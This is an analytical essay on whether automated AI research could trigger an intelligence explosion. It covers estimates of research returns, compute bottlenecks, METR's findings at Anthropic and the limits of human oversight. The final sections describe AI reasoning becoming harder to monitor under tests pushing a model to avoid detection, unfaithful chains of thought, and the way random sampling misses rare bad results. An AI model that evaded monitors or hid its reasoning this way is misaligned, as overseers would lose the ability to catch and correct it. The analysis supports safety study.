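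The historical estimates fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimates that efficiency in several areas of AI and related software doubled between 0.8 and 3.5 times for each doubling of research inputs. They also cite Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who adjusted for kinds of progress besides efficiency and estimated 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Based on this evidence, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%.

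That range includes both a sharp slowdown and a rapid acceleration. With λ at 1, an r of 0.4 means each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, so the feedback loop fades almost at once. An r of 3.6 means each doubling takes about 0.6 times as long as the one before. Even the central estimate of 1.2 implies fairly gentle acceleration, with the software having to double six times before the pace of progress doubles.

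Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, right on the boundary, but it falls so close to 1 only because the rounded estimates they use happen to match. One estimate has AI software tripling in efficiency each year, others have staff and experimental computing power also roughly tripling, and r is the ratio of the two growth rates. They also list other estimates of software progress, which would give different values of r if nothing else changed. Anson Ho's figure of tenfold a year would make r about 2.1. Hans Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text) improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, which would give 0.8 and 0.4.

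Research effort, the other half of the ratio, is changing too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, and estimates of r would be lower unless software progress sped up to match. All these estimates also assume that adding AI researchers works much like adding human ones did, which we cannot confirm from historical data.

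### Chips and factories as further loops

Davidson and colleagues describe two hardware loops that might keep the acceleration going if software alone cannot. They expect AI to automate the software loop and both hardware loops in the order shown here. Their numbers are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
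|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | about 65% | about 6 more |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | about 80% | about 5 more on Earth, and 9 beyond that using all the sun's energy |

The slowest loop, chip production, is also the most likely to accelerate. Once robots can build everything that a chip factory needs, including more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how much they can build. That puts the returns at about 1 if raw materials hold out, and any improvement in the robots pushes them higher. In chip technology, each doubling of hardware research has historically produced about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues expect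 a lower figure in future, because part of that research was physical work and chips are getting closer to their limits. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops.

An explosion could therefore come in stages. In what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls. They estimate that this gain would equal one jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4. The chip loops drive progress later, slowly at first. That stage would also involve more countries. A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and leading companies, but better chips depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a vast expansion of factories might favour China or the Gulf states.

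Revenue creates another feedback loop, which doesn't depend on AI designing or building chips. More capable models bring in more revenue, which the company spends on more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is under way within AI companies. The loop could speed up capability gains even if the wider economy hardly changed.

### How strong the loop is today

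The simple test of whether r exceeds 1 applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors tried to find out how close the partly automated loop of 2026 is to sustaining itself. They ask when there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", by which they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no staff and no computing power. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

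- the returns to research, r, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, for which they have almost no direct evidence
- how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient, which they put at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)

The last figure means that doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With two of the three quantities filled in, they could calculate the third. The loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research effort at least 15% more productive.

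They then roughly estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, or roughly 60% of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger.

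The conclusion depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. If software improves tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7% and the same 9% would exceed it. If productivity rises by Greenblatt's 1.6 times rather than four times, each point adds only about 3%, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong to reach the original threshold. An average over 16 points also hides any trend. The first few points after Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have added almost nothing, in which case the most recent ones added more than 9%.

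In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They add that the evidence for any particular obstacle to one is not overwhelming. So "not currently strong enough" is best understood as a first measurement and a poor basis for predicting what will happen in 2027.

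A loop that passed the threshold could also fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, the run would become only twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

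The acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become extraordinarily good at tasks with a clear score, including tuning training algorithms, while improving much more slowly at messier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. A narrow acceleration would somewhat weaken the later steps of the argument, since taking power from people requires more than skill at optimisation. However, they add that a narrow system might discover something that makes progress broad, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

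### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, he puts the shortfall at five to ten times. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, and to reach superhuman performance in fields where a machine can check the answers. But he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

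Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July's results were no better than those for the whole period. Based on benchmark scores, GPT-5.6 Sol would be expected to reach that success rate on tasks about four hours long, 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

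This is good evidence that AI could not run the research alone in mid-2026, which agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues found in their shadow evaluations. It is much weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still make a researcher much faster, and that also increases research effort. The flat trend is harder to dismiss, although as the models improved, researchers may have given them harder tasks of the same length.

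Naam also relies on diminishing returns, and work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas supports him on this point. As Smith describes it, they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because r can still exceed 1 if research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

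Much of the gap between Naam's five to ten times and the figure of less than two implied by Cunningham and colleagues could come from a single input, the productivity gain. Replacing their fourfold gain with Greenblatt's 1.6 would raise their estimate to the bottom of Naam's range.

### After METR's November report

Both analyses came out before METR reported on Anthropic. METR's findings weaken one of Naam's supporting arguments, which Smith summarises as the claim that AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating. There is now such a sign, at least at Anthropic, where even Toby Ord's lower reading of the data implies a 1.4-fold speed-up. The findings weaken Naam's other arguments less, because METR also found that AI contributes mainly by assisting people, and a faster pace over one year does not show that returns have stopped diminishing.

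For Cunningham and colleagues, the report mostly confirms that the loop is getting stronger. Whether it has crossed their threshold is a closer call than it was in September. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain with a newer internal model, double their figure for Claude Mythos 5. At 15% a point, research effort doubles every five ECI points. If the newer model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, and the staff's estimates are accurate, the latest gains were above the threshold.

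There are good reasons to doubt the polls, at least in part. METR gave them little weight, and individual gains do not carry over in full to a company's total research effort. METR also did not set out to measure the gain per point, which the calculation requires. The report makes it harder to be confident that the loop is too weak, but it doesn't show that the loop is strong enough. Better evidence would be a pace that kept rising while staff and computing power grew no faster than before.

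Many forecasters reacted more strongly. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a wave of people now expect highly capable AI sooner, and he thinks many of them are catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months ago. He sees a substantial chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. Earlier full automation would make r matter sooner, but it is not evidence about the value of r.

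### What a fading loop could still do

Smith doubts that the question deserves so much attention, because AI is on course to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even without an explosion. Even if that forecast is wrong, an r below 1 would be limited reassurance. If AI software triples in efficiency each year, its efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. Suppose full automation made progress five times as fast at first, and r was then only 0.7. Progress would slow from the first doubling and fall back to about its old pace after six. Those six doublings would take just under 22 months instead of nearly four years.

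Most of the gain would come early. The first three doublings, which would have taken almost two years at the old pace, would take a little over six months, or somewhat longer given the time needed to train each new model. People supervising the research would therefore be under the most pressure at the beginning, before anyone could tell whether the feedback loop was weakening.

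## What could slow the feedback down

Research needs several inputs at once, including ideas, code, judgement and chips, and AI may supply plenty of some and little of the others. The simple model of the feedback loop combines them into a single quantity, research effort, that grows as AI improves. Several of the main objections to a lasting acceleration are about inputs that would run short.

### Work that AI leaves undone

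In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a computer can finish a job if engineers can speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p, so:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that one process that is hard to speed up can hold back a whole cycle of self-improvement. In his example, if AI does 90% of the work on a project ten times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its old time and goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the remaining 10% would take as long as before, so the project could go at most ten times as fast.

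Amdahl's law could explain why Anthropic's models improved only about twice as fast as before, even though staff estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive. The two figures are consistent if AI speeds up about 55% of the work that progress depends on and none of the rest. In that case, doing the 55% instantly would raise the company's pace only from 2 to 2.2 times its old level. Extending the 12-fold speedup to 80% of the work would raise it to 3.75 times. The company would therefore gain much more from AI that helped with new kinds of work than from AI that did the same work faster.

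Nobody has measured these shares, and the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls. If the true gain is fourfold, AI must be speeding up about two-thirds of the work, and the limit is three times the old pace.

The usual reply is that the share of research tasks only people can do will shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this mathematically. In its model, better AI lets the same chips do more research, and it also cuts the human share of tasks by a fixed percentage for every 1% improvement in the technology. Under Amdahl's law, if that share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum overall speedup rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40, so the important question is how quickly the limit rises.

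In mid-2026 humans' work still included deciding what to try and when to give up, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. There is no obvious reason why AI could never learn to make these decisions. But even a better researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish, because skill does not make the chips run faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves out that bottleneck.

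### Computing power for experiments

AI research is largely empirical. When someone has an idea for training a model better, the only way to find out whether it works is to train a model. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

How serious this is depends on how well extra thought can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Let K be computing power for experiments, L research labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) the weight on computing power. A standard formula for the research effort they produce together is:

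F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies to F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If both inputs start at 1, research effort also starts at 1. With the same chips, ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. With unlimited labour, the 0.5/L term disappears and research effort only doubles, to 2. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when half of the work is sped up.

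The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, gives the limits below, again assuming equal weights and fixed computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
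| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Forethought. Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion could end early. That figure would cap AI progress at five or six times its present pace. But manufacturing may not be a good guide to AI research, and for a long time nobody had an estimate for AI itself.

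Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily swap one for the other should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, and all four did. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that the two inputs are strong substitutes and that an intelligence explosion remains possible.

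But the companies may also have bought so much computing power because, as their best models grew, they needed larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So Whitfill and Wu also ran a version that counts near-frontier experiments, meaning how many training runs on the scale of the current best models a company's research chips could carry out. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

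The data are not really enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

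The first estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of computing power is calculated differently. The paper describes the two results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes, although the difference between 0.89 and 1 is within the margin of error. Taken at face value and with equal weights, 0.89 would still allow progress more than 300 times as fast as today's, so it gives the sceptics little support.

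Their theoretical result is more solid than either number. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion requires only the familiar condition that the returns to research, r, exceed 1. With an elasticity below 1 and fixed chips, an explosion can happen only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers would then have been enough to start one. With an elasticity of exactly 1, speed has no ceiling, but r has to be higher. If labour and computing power have equal weights, r has to exceed 2, because only half of the research input is growing.

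Forethought's main reply is that research needs experiments, and computing power matters only because experiments run on it. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This reply does not work against Whitfill and Wu's second version, because better algorithms also make the largest training run more powerful, so an experiment that keeps pace with that run needs as much computing power as before.

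Researchers may not need near-frontier experiments at all. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments anyone could run fell considerably over the past ten years. If these experiments were indispensable, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and there is no sign that it did. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against 0.7 or 0.8, because companies were also hiring many more researchers, which may have partly offset the drop in experiments.

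Better researchers could also learn more from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu's model includes this possibility, but a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change their conclusion. To get past the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from smaller tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency has improved faster at large scale than at small scale. This is a reason to doubt that AI could do so, because it suggests that small experiments miss some of the improvements that matter most.

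Forethought also objects that the formula is being applied far outside the range of the data used to estimate it. Economists typically estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many thousands of times. Those estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

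Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The estimate is based mostly on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited talent could do with today's chips, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

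Automated researchers also need chips to run on, so Cunningham and colleagues list the computing power that runs AI models as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside experiments, training, data and human labour. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among these uses, and running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. METR saw no serious bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but Anthropic is still adding chips, so we can infer little from this about an acceleration without new ones.

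### Friction and complexity

In his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are now central to building their successors but still expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that a runaway loop must be closed, amplify itself and keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

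The feedback could slow because the research AI does best is narrow. An agent is very good at lowering a model's error on a test when told to, but people don't always find a model with fewer test errors more useful. Lambert says that in the later stages of training a leading model, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about "AutoML", software that would search for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

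The other important source is coordination. A researcher gets a lot out of three or four AI agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks for them every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, because agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He adds that companies will not hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI systems without people deciding how to allocate it, though he considers this a minor obstacle.

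These points rest on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that the better we understand intelligence, the harder it becomes to understand it further.

The evidence since March is mixed. The shadow evaluations support Lambert's point about narrowness, because the agents handled the engineering but failed at the research. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace does not contradict him. He predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, and progress at a faster but steady pace is still linear. He would find it much harder to explain a further rise in the pace in 2027 without a matching rise in staff or chips.

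His argument has a gap, because a loop can lose a good deal to friction in each round and still accelerate. Duplicated work lowers r, but the historical estimates of r already include the duplication, office politics and failed coordination of human researchers. Friction is an additional objection only if it slows AI researchers more than it slowed people.

In the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a critic objected that identical AI systems lack the different ideas and backgrounds that human researchers bring. The reply was that a company hiring more engineers draws on a fixed pool of talent, so its new hires get worse on average, whereas copies of one talented engineer would all start out equally good and could retrain and come up with new ideas. The critic then accepted that the first couple of copies would add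 roughly their full value, but argued that a company staffed entirely by copies would produce groupthink because they would all share the original engineer's blind spots. Both effects are probably real, and the disagreement is mainly about what happens when there are very many copies.

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a more sweeping version of the case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on tools, culture and surroundings as much as on brains, and that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. When one part of a system improves itself, he wrote, the other parts inevitably become bottlenecks. His best example of a self-improving system was science, which he thought advanced linearly even though its tools kept getting better. He had made the same point in his 2012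 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, noting that scientific progress had stayed linear while the number of scientists grew exponentially.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly his Singularity Institute. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but still had ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast, but surely not unchanged. He also pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed human institutions and did not expect a single AI system to share their failings.

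Chollet's claim that brains are not a bottleneck has held up poorly. If METR is roughly right, help with thinking and coding accounts for most of a doubling at Anthropic. His claim about the other parts of the system has held up better, and Yudkowsky concedes much of it by guessing that a 1,000-fold speedup in part of the work would yield only a 50-fold speedup overall. By Amdahl's law, that guess implies that about 2% of the work does not speed up at all, which removes 95% of the potential gain.

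### Ideas that get harder to find

An obvious explanation for Chollet's straight line is that each discovery takes more effort than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one.

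Thorstad's example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. The semiconductor industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly expanding its research, because each unit of research achieved one-eighteenth as much at the end of that period as at the start. He argues that replacing people with AI would not remove the problem, because the remaining improvements are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

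This is a strong argument that research gets harder, but hardly anyone on the other side denies that, and their models already include it through r. Eth and Davidson argue from historical data that under full automation the feedback could still outweigh this effect. Moore's law is consistent with their argument. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. If the industry's research staff had grown in proportion to the power of its chips, as the number of AI researchers would under full automation, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold decline in research productivity. Chips may be an unusually favourable case, and the estimates for AI software are much closer to 1.

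Thorstad also argues that intelligence may not improve exponentially even if chips or algorithms do, an objection that the reply about r does not address. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

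That comparison depends partly on the choice of scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, each additional 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. For the feedback loop, the relevant scale is how much research an AI system gets done, and we have very little data on that. Thorstad is right that defenders of an explosion need to show that better software improves research ability enough, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on this link.

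He also warns against extending a trend just because it is steep. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. AI progress would have to keep accelerating across many orders of magnitude to match Good's or Bostrom's scenarios, and a few early years of rapid progress are weak evidence that it will.

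Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue only against the prediction that machines will surpass people by about as much as people surpass mice. He grants that early-stage research often shows constant or even increasing returns, and that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten progress that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A system might not need to go much further than that to evade its developers.

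### What would stop an explosion and what would delay it

An obstacle can stop an explosion only if it persists as AI improves. An explosion would stop if ideas got harder to find so quickly that r fell below 1, or if AI could never take over some essential work. It would also stop if the supply of chips were fixed and research labor were a poor substitute for them, with an elasticity of substitution well below 1.

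Most of Lambert's frictions would only delay an intelligence explosion. They make each round of improvement slower or more wasteful, but the rounds still get shorter as long as r stays above 1 despite them. Work that AI cannot yet do has a similar effect. So does the time it takes to train a new model, at least until the rounds become too short to fit the training in. Physical limits would eventually end an explosion, but perhaps only after enormous gains.

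Limited computing power may or may not slow the feedback down. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of chips doubles the maximum pace of progress, so new chip factories would keep raising that maximum. Progress would then follow the supply of chips, which people can anticipate and governments can influence. The need for more chips seems the most serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone, but the evidence for it is two contradictory estimates.

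Even without an explosion, progress could be too fast to manage. A limit of ten times today's pace would rule out a runaway acceleration but still allow a decade of progress in a year. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes from the philosophical debate that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that changes that matter for safety could credibly happen within a short time. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson likewise defend a weak version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one and much easier to support.

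Even a steady two- or threefold speed-up would probably strain supervision, mainly where supervision takes a fixed amount of time. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. During a review of that length, a company would make 22 weeks' worth of progress at twice the old pace, or 33 weeks' worth at three times the old pace. If a law took two years to pass, the company would make four or six years' worth of progress in that time.

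A steady pace is easier to manage than an accelerating one because a company can plan for it, hire more reviewers and use AI for some of the checking. Thorstad adds that slower progress gives people longer to learn from what AI systems do and gives rival developers time to catch up, which makes it harder for any one system to dominate. These are good reasons to think that supervision could keep up if productivity doubled, provided that companies use some of the gain for supervision.

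## Whether people could keep supervising automated research

To supervise research, people have to understand what the researchers are doing and be able to correct it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the supervision a company needs and the supervision it achieves the "oversight gap". Automation could narrow this gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them around the clock, which would be unacceptable with people. Researchers who no longer write code also have more time to check the agents' work, though they may spend it making models more capable instead.

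Automation could also make research harder to supervise. AI systems might produce more than reviewers can read, new models might arrive before anyone has understood the old ones, and some of the work might be too hard for people to follow however much time they had. There is little data on how serious these problems are. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors made by AI.

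### More output than anyone can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, compares how much AI agents could write with how much people could read. He imagines 10,000 agents doing research, each writing 1,000 tokens a second (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models produce), or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day on average. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio would reach about a million by September 2030.

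The writing speed Lermen assumes is probably too high. He takes it from an Nvidia report on running Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, at 1,000 tokens a second for a single user. Nvidia was demonstrating fast hardware, and a company running thousands of agents on a larger model would probably get far fewer tokens a second from each. At an average of 50 tokens a second, the ratio would be about 500 instead of 10,000. Lermen is right that even much smaller numbers would still leave an enormous amount to supervise.

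But people don't need to read everything. The head of a laboratory doesn't read every note her staff make, and most of what an AI agent writes is drafts, failed attempts and routine code. If only one token in 1,000 mattered to a reviewer, Lermen's original ratio would shrink from 10,000 to 10. His estimate therefore shows not that supervision must fail, but that people would depend on a summary, a sample or another AI system to choose what they see, and supervision would be only as good as that choice.

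Random sampling is the simplest way to choose which results to check. Suppose a company has 30,000 agents that each produce one result a day, and a reviewer can check 20 results a day. Checking everything would take 1,500 reviewers, while checking a random 2%, or 600 results, would take only 30. If the reviewers recognise every bad result they see, they will still miss a single bad result 98% of the time. If there are 100 bad results that day, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

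Sampling therefore reveals common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. Thirty people can estimate how often the agents make mistakes, but they can't guarantee that no corrupted training data gets through. If one agent produced a bad result every day, the reviewers would need about five weeks to have a better-than-even chance of catching one. And when they catch one bad result out of 100, most of the others remain in place unless the reviewers can find a common cause and search for it.

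Reviewers' ability to recognise bad work matters as much as how much of it they see. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers of medical papers found only 27% of the errors researchers had planted, according to *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, an article on the Polish technology site GeekWeek. If the company's reviewers did no better, their chance of catching at least one of the 100 bad results would fall from 87% to about 42%.

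A sensible company would check the riskiest work first, such as changes to training data or to the software that monitors the agents, rather than sample purely at random. This helps a lot when people can tell in advance which work is risky, but much less when the danger comes from something that looks routine.

Reviewers also get complacent. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, which found that people stop double-checking a system after its first few results turn out fine. False alarms also make people less careful. Even when an alarm is correct, people learn only that something is wrong, not how to fix it.

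### Less time between models

METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives their completion dates as July, August–September and September–October 2026. No public evidence shows that each model built the next, but a team that needed three months to understand the July model would have been about two models behind when it finished.

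Even without automated research, effective compute is growing fast enough to leave reviewers little time. Lermen combines the seven-month doubling of computing power with an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so effective compute doubles about every 3.7 months. He expects automation to shorten this doubling time, but his simple growth model leaves out the bottlenecks that could prevent that.

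A short interval between models matters less if each is only slightly different from the last, because reviewers can reuse their tests and most of what they have learned. Their work would be harder if models arrived faster and also differed more. Early warning signs would also have less time to influence research and decisions, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2021 passage that AI Impacts quotes.

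### Results that reviewers cannot follow

More reviewers and more time will not help if people cannot understand the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives several reasons to expect AI systems' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. AI systems make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Training a system on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Eventually, AI systems' arguments might rely on concepts that people do not have.

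Researchers who stop doing hands-on work could also lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to find errors, as Chan and colleagues warn. One employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one remark, but it comes from a company where people still direct the research.

Checking agents one at a time may not be enough either. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

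For now, AI models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Other AI systems can read this "chain of thought", which lets supervisors check for bad intentions as well as bad results. They cannot read a human researcher's thoughts in this way. The check is imperfect because models do not always write down the reasoning that leads to their answers.

This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI considers Astra the better aligned of the two, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

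The two findings are hard to interpret together, because a model could receive fewer flags either by behaving better or because its misbehaviour was harder to see. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including a new set of alignment tests. It also says the results show a need for ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a design that lets a model do more of its computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on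 an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. A standard would help because a company that gave up an efficient design on its own would be at a disadvantage. Lermen points out that automated research adds a further risk, because an AI researcher trying to make models more efficient might adopt less readable designs itself.

### When checking is easier than producing

A lot of research is easier to check than to produce. In Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code, finding the improvements is hard, but anyone can run the finished code and time it. A computer can also check a formal mathematical proof. For work like this, the amount of output is hardly a problem, since a program can check all 30,000 results in the example above.

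Automatic checks work only when they capture what people want. METR's 2025 trial showed that code can pass every automatic test and still fail a manual review. A proper review can also require rare expertise. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations had already spent months on the same questions, and few companies could assign someone with that experience to every result.

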